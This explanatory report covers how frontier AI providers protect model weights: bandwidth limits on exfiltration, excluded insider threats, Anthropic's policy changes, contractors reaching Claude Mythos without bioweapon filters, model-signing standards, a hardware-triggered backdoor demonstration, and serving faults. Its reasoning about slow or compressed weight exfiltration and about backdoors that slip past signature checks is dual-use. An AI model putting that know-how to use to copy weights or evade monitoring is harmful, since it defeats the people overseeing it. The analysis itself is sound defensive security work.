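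- **Control of what software may run.** Company devices block programs that are not on an approved list. Ordinary antivirus software looks for programs known to be harmful, whereas an approved list also stops harmful programs that nobody has seen before. Anthropic claims only that this, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware".
- **Limits on outbound data.** Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

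Anthropic also tightened its review of changes to sensitive code. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, at the low end of the 5–10% the company had expected to need to meet the standard.

### How an outbound limit buys time

A thief has to reach the weights and then get them out, and limiting outbound bandwidth slows the second step. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte (eight trillion bits) and the provider limits traffic leaving the secure environment to ten megabits per second. A thief who used the whole allowance would need about nine days to copy the weights out. Over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits per second, the same transfer would take under 15 minutes.

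Those nine days help only if someone notices the transfer. A thief could use a tenth of the allowance, hide the transfer among ordinary traffic and finish in three months. Researchers reported in January 2026 that a thief could compress the weights heavily before sending them and still have a usable model, which would shorten the transfer accordingly.

The provider cannot set the limit at zero, because it has to send answers to customers. But text needs little bandwidth, and ten megabits per second is enough for roughly 200,000 words every second. Moving checkpoints between data centres takes far more, so a provider that does this needs exceptions to the limit, and a thief could use any of them to get the weights out.

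Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025. It expected to lower the permitted transfer rates over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. Its next steps also included reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and it thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

### The attackers Anthropic left out

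ASL-3 covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic expressly excludes:

- state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic in particular, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider;
- about ten other groups with state-level resources that could develop new methods of attack using unknown software flaws;
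- "sophisticated" insiders.

Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill, so the word is misleading. These insiders have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. The two-person rule still applies to them, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop a determined insider.

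Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained the change in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. But a single employee could post the weights online, and large numbers of people would then have them.

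Another objection, made in the critical post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, is that weights can be no safer than the data centres that hold them. The post argues that because ASL-3 covers corporate spies, Anthropic has to be able to withstand a spying team inside a cloud company that hosts its models, and that it probably cannot. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including prior approval for access, audit logs and protection against insiders. These controls would answer the objection if the partners implement them fully, but the public cannot check whether they do.

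### RSP 3.0: from commitments to goals

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, its own plans fall well short of its recommendations:

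| If a model could... | Anthropic recommends for the industry | Anthropic plans for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Security roughly at RAND's SL4, depending on the likely attackers | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Automate AI research | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive | Ambitious security research projects, and central logs of critical development work, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious insiders |

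Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for the industry both now cover the insiders it excluded in 2025, but the recommendations are more demanding. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious employees with the most access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, while it plans only to look for concerning behaviour in the logs itself.

Anthropic (2026) said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, and cited RAND's judgment on SL5. It could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought that would defeat their purpose. Its new policy adds that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

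In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, since Anthropic itself judges whether the safety argument it promises to make is good. GovAI, an AI governance research group, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, and welcomes the new policy's regular risk reports. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

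Anthropic's reasons are plausible for SL5 but weaker for lower levels, where a company could still promise to delay a model until it met a particular standard. Anthropic now faces some embarrassment if it misses a goal, whereas under a commitment it should have delayed the model.

In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for experimental security projects in its public roadmap from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the projects' aims. It said it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, but had done little work on the physical protection they would need. It now aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027.

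Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps a separate document for its duties under California's SB 53, so the state may have a harder time enforcing a promise about weights that appears only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

### OpenAI's and Google's commitments

OpenAI and Google also require stronger security as models become more capable. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its own security standard for models it classes as High. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified controls strong enough for that level. This promise is firmer than Anthropic's current one, but OpenAI decides both when a model is Critical and which controls are strong enough.

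Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security around SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, and around SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google has said that whether it adopts such measures may depend on whether other developers do the same. Google's levels are the easiest to compare because outsiders can look up RAND's definitions. On that scale, ASL-3 comes close to SL3 because it covers organised cybercrime, but falls short because it excludes the insiders with the most access.

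### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos

In April 2026, members of an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg first reported the incident. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials.

Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices. Other hackers had stolen that information from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. A person involved supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had used Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

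Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same breach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a software flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April, cut off access within 90 minutes, and found that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data. The month, the model and the involvement of contractors match Bloomberg's story, but Bloomberg described the use of a contractor's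 existing credentials, not a software flaw.

In either case, the main ASL-3 controls on weights would not have helped. Nobody asked to open the weights file, so the two-person rule did not apply, and the outbound limits allowed the model's answers through as they would for any customer. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but someone outside the company had to alert it.

The August report also revealed a larger failure. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the contractors' platforms from May 2025, when it activated ASL-3, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had built its defences against theft partly to stop people from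 using a model without safeguards, and it gave contractors access to models without those filters for eleven months.

### Access, theft and copying

It matters whether outsiders used a model without permission, stole its weights, or copied it by training another model on its answers (distillation). News reports sometimes call all of these cases "leaks".

| Event | What the outsider gets | Can the provider end it? | Duty it tests |
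|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | Answers from the real model | Yes, by cancelling the key or account | Controlling access to the hosted model |
| Theft of weights | The model itself | No | Protecting stored weights |
| Copying through answers | Another model that imitates some of its abilities | It can cut off further answers but cannot recall the imitation | Monitoring how people use the hosted model |

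The Mythos case was unauthorised use. Anthropic has all three duties in the table on its own API, but AWS hosts the model on Bedrock and so has to control access and monitor use there.

A paying customer can distill a model by collecting its answers, without breaking in. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers an attempt successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make another model noticeably better at high-risk tasks in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. A limit on outbound bandwidth would hardly slow this down. If each transcript ran to 100,000 characters, 10,000 of them would fit in one gigabyte and pass through a ten-megabit-per-second limit in under 15 minutes.

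Anthropic instead tries to make the transcripts less useful for training. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and for Fable 5 it also has a smaller model shorten the comments Claude writes between steps of a task. When researchers trained other models on the altered transcripts, the gains in coding and hacking were clearly smaller, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

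Anthropic expects that as it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, people who want a model without safeguards will have more reason to steal the weights. A provider that improves its API protections therefore also has to improve the security of its stored weights.

### What outsiders can verify

Customers can verify very little about how a provider stores its weights. Anthropic's staff can compare hashes to confirm that a stored file has not changed, but a matching hash does not rule out theft, because copying a file leaves the original intact. When Anthropic announces that nobody took any weights, outsiders are relying on its logs and its interpretation of them. Outside auditors are involved in its SOC 2 and ISO certifications, but the certificates do not let the public check whether a particular attacker could steal the weights.

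Anthropic publishes more than these certificates, but not enough detail to settle the matter. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval, outbound limits and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted the report's caveats about six of the controls and did not identify which six. In the report, it acknowledges that some attackers remain out of scope and adds that no frontier developer can currently stop the strongest ones.

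Providers have good reason to keep some of this secret. A thief who knew the exact outbound limit would know how slowly to send the file, and a list of machines exempt from the limit would show where to start. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for redacting its roadmap. The argument is much weaker for past test results. A provider could disclose when outsiders last tried to steal the weights in an exercise, whether they succeeded, and whether it has fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic has disclosed that auditors of its early ASL-3 design made "important suggestions", but not what these were or whether it adopted them all.

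An outside reviewer could read the redacted parts without helping attackers. Under Anthropic's rules for such reviews, reviewers receive a nearly complete risk report, keep confidential details private and publish their opinion of the redactions. But Anthropic requires a review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request one. As of August it had not done so, according to The Next Web. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, so some people know what the six caveats are, but this rule doesn't guarantee that anyone outside Anthropic will read it.

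## Signed model files: the OpenSSF Model Signing standard

Hashes and digital signatures can reveal tampering with a model's weights, but not copying. Someone who alters a model between the provider and the user could plant a backdoor or weaken the model's refusals without changing the file's name or size.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on open-source software security, has a standard for signing models so that recipients can detect such changes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Its four authors work for Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company.

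### How a provider signs a model

A model usually arrives as a folder of files. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 15 large weight files at the top level of its folder, plus a tokenizer, some configuration files and a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads. Under OMS, one signature covers the whole folder:

1. **Hash every file.** The signing software computes a hash of each file, for example with SHA-256, a common method that turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
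2. **List the hashes.** It writes the name and hash of each file into a list called a manifest.
3. **Sign the manifest.** The signer has two linked keys. The private key, which the signer keeps secret, produces the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.
4. **Record the signer's identity.** The software can attach a certificate that links the public key to a company or an account.
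5. **Enter the signature in a public log.** This step applies only if the signer uses Sigstore, a free service for signing software, with its public log.

The software saves the result as a separate file and leaves the model files untouched.

Signers can use their company's own certificates, a certificate they issued to themselves, or a bare key with no name attached. With Sigstore, an engineer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a work email account, and receives a short-lived certificate for a temporary key. The company has no long-term key to guard, but anyone who takes over the engineer's account can sign models in the engineer's name. The public log helps reveal this misuse because nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The documentation for the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, suggests that signers watch the log for entries they did not make.

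By default, the tool signs everything in the model folder except the files belonging to git, a program that tracks changes, according to Sigstore's documentation. This broad coverage is sensible because a change outside the weights can still affect the answers. The change history of *gpt-oss-120b* shows that, after uploading the model, OpenAI edited the chat template and a setting that controls when the model stops writing. A signature on the weights alone would not have detected either edit. However, a provider has to sign the folder again even after correcting a typo in the instructions.

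### What the recipient's software checks

The recipient gives the verification software the model folder, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The software checks that the signature matches the manifest and came from the expected signer. If the signer used Sigstore's log, the software also checks for proof that the log contains the signature. It then hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest.

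Suppose the travel agency downloads a small model with three files. The hashes below are invented and shortened to six characters:

| File | Hash in the provider's manifest | After one byte of the weights changes | After someone replaces all three files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4f9a1c | b07e52 | 93d5e8 |
| Tokenizer | 7c21d0 | 7c21d0 | 1ab6f4 |
| Configuration | e85b36 | e85b36 | 60cf7d |

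If an attacker changes one byte of the weights, the hash of the weights changes and the software reports a mismatch. The attacker could edit the manifest to list the new hash, b07e52, but the provider's signature would no longer match the manifest. Signing the edited manifest as the provider would require the provider's private key.

The attacker could instead replace all three files, write a new manifest and sign it with a different key. Every hash would then match and the signature would be valid. The check would still fail if the agency had set its software to accept only the provider's signature. It would pass if the agency accepted any valid signature, or if it took the public key from the same folder as the model. The agency therefore has to learn who should have signed the model from a source that the attacker does not control.

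NVIDIA instructs users to verify a model with an NVIDIA certificate downloaded from the same online catalogue as the model. An attacker who took over the catalogue could in principle replace the model, signature and certificate together. A customer who had saved the certificate from an earlier download would notice the difference.

A check can fail even if nobody has attacked the model. IBM tells users to fetch the full weight files before they verify its models and to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified a file in their copy. A user who hasn't fetched the full files may have only small placeholders, whose hashes won't match.

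### Who signs their models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature does not protect against changes made earlier, between training and packaging.

One of the signed models in NVIDIA's announcement is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A customer who verifies that copy learns that NVIDIA published it. NVIDIA may well have received the right files from Meta, but its signature does not show that Meta confirmed this.

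According to Soule and Bergmann in *IBM Granite 4.0*, IBM signs all checkpoints of its Granite 4 models before release and ships each with a signature file called model.sig. The expected signer is an IBM account named "Granite.Preview", and IBM still labels model signing an experimental feature that might change in incompatible ways. A signature shows only who signed the files and that they have not changed since. IBM's announcement therefore overstates what signing achieves when it cites the signatures, together with an ISO certification, as confirming that the models follow good practice in "security, governance and transparency". The certification may be evidence of such practice, but the signatures are not.

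Google's Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and models, is also adopting the standard, according to HiddenLayer.

Signing does not appear to be routine among the best-known open-weight models. In October 2025, about two months after its release, gpt-oss-120b had no signature file in its main folder on Hugging Face. The page marked the latest change, an edit to the introductory text, as "verified". That label is easy to mistake for a signature on the model, but it is about who made the edit.

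It is unclear whether two recent releases carry signatures: Ergo, which Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December, and Large 4, whose weights Mistral released in October. A customer can look for a signature file in the download and should treat the model as unsigned until it finds one. A customer may also run a signed model without verifying the signature. Ergo's Hugging Face page, for example, gives commands that download and start the model in the popular programs Transformers and vLLM, with no separate step to verify a signature.

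### What a valid signature leaves open

A signer can sign a false claim. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) has recipients decide whether to trust a signer before checking the signature. If a signed claim later turns out to be false, recipients can reduce their trust in everything else that signer publishes. A signature still helps with accountability, because a provider that signed a bad model cannot easily deny having released it.

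A signer may also unknowingly approve a harmful file. Google (2025) warns that some formats for saving models allow an attacker to hide a program in the file and have it run when someone loads the model. If the provider signs the file without scanning it, the valid signature also covers the hidden program.

Even an authentic, undamaged file may not work. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested compressed models from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Patodiya gave 305 files a short programming test and then ran the suspicious ones on 164 tasks. Seven files solved six tasks or fewer, and six of those seven files solved none. They produced text at normal speed, without crashing or giving an error message, but the text was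 useless as code.

Patodiya first concluded that the files were defective conversions, but corrected this after rebuilding five of them from the original weights. The rebuilt files' weights all matched the library's, so nobody had corrupted the library's files. The person who made them had followed the recipe exactly, but the recipe did not work for those models. For one model, adding a calibration step, which uses sample text to judge which rounding errors matter most, raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four failing compression levels. The uncalibrated recipe worked on a smaller model from the same family, so a publisher has to test each compressed version separately.

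If the library had signed all 305 files, the seven broken ones would still have passed verification. A test of about 30 seconds per file would have caught them, but Ollama did not mention one on its pages. Two months later, the library was still serving the five rebuilt files unchanged. All the failures were in heavily compressed versions of small models, so they are not evidence that frontier models have the same problem. They do show that a publisher needs to test the exact file it distributes, even if the original model passed every test.

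Compressing a model also changes its hash, so the file no longer matches the developer's signed manifest, and whoever made the new file has to sign it. The new signature does not show who trained the model. One of the broken files, a version of Phi-3.5, also appeared byte for byte on Hugging Face under two unrelated names. Each uploader could have signed it validly without having trained or even compressed the model.

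The same model file can also behave differently on different machines. In November 2026 the security firm CertiK demonstrated a backdoor called Weight2Shell in a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that CertiK ran the model with identical weights on two machines and gave it the same greeting. The model replied politely on a server with an NVIDIA A100 chip, but on an Apple laptop it made the software around it open the Calculator app.

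The Calculator was a harmless stand-in for any command the software had permission to run. Both copies had the same hash, so both would have passed a signature check. A company that tested the model only on the server would have found nothing wrong. A customer should therefore test a model from an unfamiliar source on the hardware that will run it before relying on it.

### When the customer never receives a file

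Customers of a hosted model cannot check a signature, because they receive only the model's answers and have no weights to compare the signature with. OpenSSF considers signing especially important because the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. If both teams work for the provider, signing is an internal control that helps the company make sure its staff handle the right file.

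Google recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every use, including when someone uploads it to a model hub or selects it for deployment. A provider could use these signatures to make sure it sells the checkpoint it tested. The testing team would sign the manifest of the checkpoint that passed, and the servers would load only a checkpoint with that signature. An engineer who picked the wrong checkpoint would then get an error instead of deploying an untested model.

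This works only if the people who can change the weights cannot also sign them. Otherwise, one engineer could alter a model and sign the altered version. Requiring a second person to approve each signature would help, as it does for access to stored weights. The provider may also want a private log, which OMS permits, because entries in a public log could reveal the existence of unreleased models.

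Two controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security requirements, specify when to check signatures, which CoSAI's framework does not. MDS-08 calls for hash checks at least once a year or after a model changes hands. MDS-09 calls for signature verification whenever a model changes hands or someone loads it. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) also has auditors confirm that weights and checkpoints are "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment".

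MDS-09 is the more valuable of the two for a hosted model. With only a yearly check, a company could serve customers from an altered file for months before anyone noticed. A check at every load would stop the file at the next restart. The files for gpt-oss-120b total 196 GB, so hashing them at one gigabyte per second would take a little over three minutes. That delay is tolerable for one server but more of a nuisance for a company that starts hundreds to meet a rush of requests. The company could shorten it by hashing several files at once.

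The yearly check is still useful for old checkpoints that nobody loads, because a provider that has to retrain from one would want to know it is intact.

For a model on Amazon Bedrock, the provider gives the weights to AWS, so AWS could verify the provider's signature as an outside recipient. On a provider's own API, customers depend on the provider to check signatures and on an auditor to confirm that it did.

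A provider could give its API customers firmer assurance about which model they are using by publishing the hash of each pinned version, which would reveal practically nothing about the weights. Customers could not check the hash, but an auditor could compare it with the files on the provider's servers. If the system card listed the same hash, the auditor could also confirm that the published test results were for the model on sale. A provider that serves several compressed versions under one name would have to publish a hash for each, so customers would at least know that more than one version exists.

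### Build records and hardware attestation

A model signature identifies the finished files but need not describe how the provider made them. That information can go in a build record, for which SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets rules. In SLSA's format, a record describes the build process and its inputs and identifies each output. For a language model, the inputs could include the training code, the starting checkpoint and the hashes of the datasets.

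Maruseac and colleagues want OMS signatures to include details such as training-data sources and the hardware used. These signed records could form part of a provider's dataset lineage, especially if the training system writes them automatically.

Outsiders can check some build records by repeating the work. Patodiya did this with the compressed files, using the recipe suggested by the information inside them. Repeating the training of a frontier model would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce identical weights, so an auditor would have to compare the training record with the provider's logs and stored data.

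An Internet-Draft by Sharif, an individual proposal that has not been adopted as a standard, would extend signing to training data and compressed models. The provider would combine the hashes of all its training documents into one hash and sign it, so it could not change the list unnoticed after a lawsuit began. For compressed models, a signed record would link the smaller file to the original and include the amount of error that compression introduced in each layer.

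Sharif would link a signing key to a particular deployed model and use that key to sign each answer, giving customers a signature to verify with every response. But whoever controls the key can sign anything, so a host could send the question to a cheaper model and sign the answer with the expensive model's key.

Hardware attestation could make that harder. Some processors can compute a hash of the software they load and sign it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer's software can check that signature against the manufacturer's certificate before it sends a question. If the hashed software checks the weights and is the only software that can use the answer-signing key, the customer has evidence beyond the host's word that the stated model produced the answer.

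The customer would still need to know which hashes to expect, so the provider would have to publish them or show them to an auditor. Someone independent would also have to inspect the measured software, since a program that secretly forwards questions elsewhere can still have a valid hash. The host physically controls the machine, so it is the party best placed to attack the chip. Hardware attestation would also not detect a faulty model. If the provider had loaded one of Patodiya's broken files, the chip would have attested to it correctly.

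## Faults in serving the model: Anthropic's incidents of 2025 and 2026

A signature or a chip's attestation can confirm which weights a server has loaded, but not that the server runs them correctly. In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse for some customers, although the model's weights had not changed. In an engineering postmortem published on 17 September, Anthropic traced all three faults to the infrastructure around the model.

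### Requests on the wrong servers

In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. From 5 August, the router wrongly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for the longer context window. These requests got worse answers, and Anthropic does not explain why.

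On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads work among servers. The change sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

Even the early rate could affect many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can easily send that many, and about 30% of them had at least one message go to the wrong servers. A conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so the errors came in clusters, and one user could run into many of them while another noticed none.

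### Stray characters in the answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPUs, AI chips made by Google. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

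At the end of August 2025, Anthropic announced that a change to its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Complaints about declining quality were justified in this case, though the software blogger Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The answers got worse even though Anthropic appears to have kept its promise not to change a released model's weights.

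The dates suggest the notice was about the same fault. If so, Anthropic undid the change on Opus 4.1 five days earlier than on Sonnet 4.

### How the likeliest word disappeared

The third fault was in the software that chooses each next word. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model computes these probabilities:

| Next word | Correct probability | Probability if the software loses "Canberra" |
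|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.62 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Melbourne | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The two remaining probabilities add up to only 0.38, so the software divides each by 0.38 to make them add up to 1. The model has computed the right answer, but the user never sees it. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always takes the most probable word, so the answer would always be Sydney instead of Canberra.

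Anthropic's models compute these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor is built for 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. The compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time and left others at 16. The word ranked most probable could then differ between steps when it should have been the same.

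In a simplified example, a computer rounds a probability of 0.6225 to about 0.6211 in this 16-bit format. If one step records the highest probability as 0.6225, and the next keeps only words whose rounded probability is at least that high, it drops the most probable word.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word was sometimes dropped at a temperature of zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch that caused the problem. They removed the workaround on 26 August, believing it was no longer needed.

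But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together). A customer's chance of getting a sensible answer could therefore depend on how many other requests the chip was handling.

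The fault could also appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and later found reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact search, after finding that the exact method had become much faster.

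### A month from onset to repair

The postmortem and the notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing error begins; users start reporting worse answers early in the month |
| 25–26 August | Two deployments introduce the other faults |
| Late August | Anthropic opens an investigation |
| 29 August | The load-balancing change makes the routing error worse, and complaints surge |
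| 31 August | The routing error peaks at 16% |
| 2 September | Anthropic removes the configuration that produced stray characters |
| 4 September | It deploys a fix for the router and undoes the word-choice change on Haiku 3.5 |
| 9 September | It posts a notice describing two of the faults |
| 12 September | It undoes the word-choice change on Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix finishes reaching Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud |
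| 17 September | Anthropic publishes the postmortem, with the fix still on its way to Amazon Bedrock |

Anthropic gives several reasons for taking so long. Its tests did not show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read customers' conversations, which made it harder to find examples. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

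The privacy rules are worth keeping, but they only partly explain why Anthropic had trouble detecting the fault. Software can look for Thai characters in answers to English questions without an engineer reading the answers, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before deployment.

Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on "noisy evaluations", meaning tests whose scores vary by chance. Suppose the right servers pass 80% of a set of test questions and the wrong servers pass 60%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average falls from 80% to 79.84%. Chance alone commonly moves the score on a 1,000-question test by more than a percentage point, so Anthropic would need about 250,000 questions to detect the drop. If it tested each group of servers separately, a few hundred questions would reveal the 20-point gap.

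### The Claude Code changes of 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained again, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the problems to three changes to the product. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. They did not affect the API, and the model's weights had not changed.

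| Change | In force | Deliberate? | What Anthropic told users at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Yes | A release note and a message in the product |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Deleting it once was deliberate; deleting it on every turn was a bug | Nothing in the changelog |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Yes, though Anthropic did not expect worse code | Nothing in the changelog |

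Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to "medium". Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium but much shorter waits on most tasks. The release note, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces, called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and did not mention the lower test results.

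Users could switch back, but most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The record of the reversal is somewhat unclear. The 7 April entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* lists high effort as restored for several groups but does not mention individual Pro and Max subscribers, though the March note had mentioned Max. By 23 April, the default was high or above for everyone.

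Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a temporary processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which reduces the processing needed for the next request. After an hour without activity the cache is gone, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on the forum Hacker News that, in a session of 900,000 tokens, this could use up a sizeable part of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic therefore decided, in the idle-session change, to drop the old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session.

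The bug made Claude Code drop it again on every later turn, so Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had started. The change was meant to save users' allowances, but the repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people's allowances ran out unusually fast.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic described stale sessions as a "corner case". Willison (2026), however, reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* having 11 stale sessions open, and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in recent ones.

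The third change was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

In all three cases the API carried out Claude Code's requests as sent. A customer who sent the same test questions to the API every week would have found nothing wrong, because the settings, the deleted reasoning and the extra instruction came from Claude Code. That is good news for the travel agency, which writes its own system prompt. For someone who pays for Claude Code, the provider's duty to serve what it promised has to cover those settings as well as the model.

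### Does the cloud company answer for the platform?

AWS's *Build AI agents that scale* describes Amazon Bedrock as "operated entirely by AWS". CoSAI likewise makes the cloud company accountable for the computing infrastructure, while the model provider answers for the model's safety systems. The 2025 faults offer a rough test of how cleanly the two can be separated:

| Where customers reached Claude | Highest reported misrouting | Stray characters | Word-choice fault |
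|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | No | No |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% of requests | No | No |

By these figures, customers of the cloud companies were much better off. About one Sonnet 4 request in 560 was misrouted on Bedrock at the peak, and fewer than one in 250,000 on Vertex AI. Two of the faults never reached either platform. This supports the idea that a separate host partly protects customers from a provider's mistakes.

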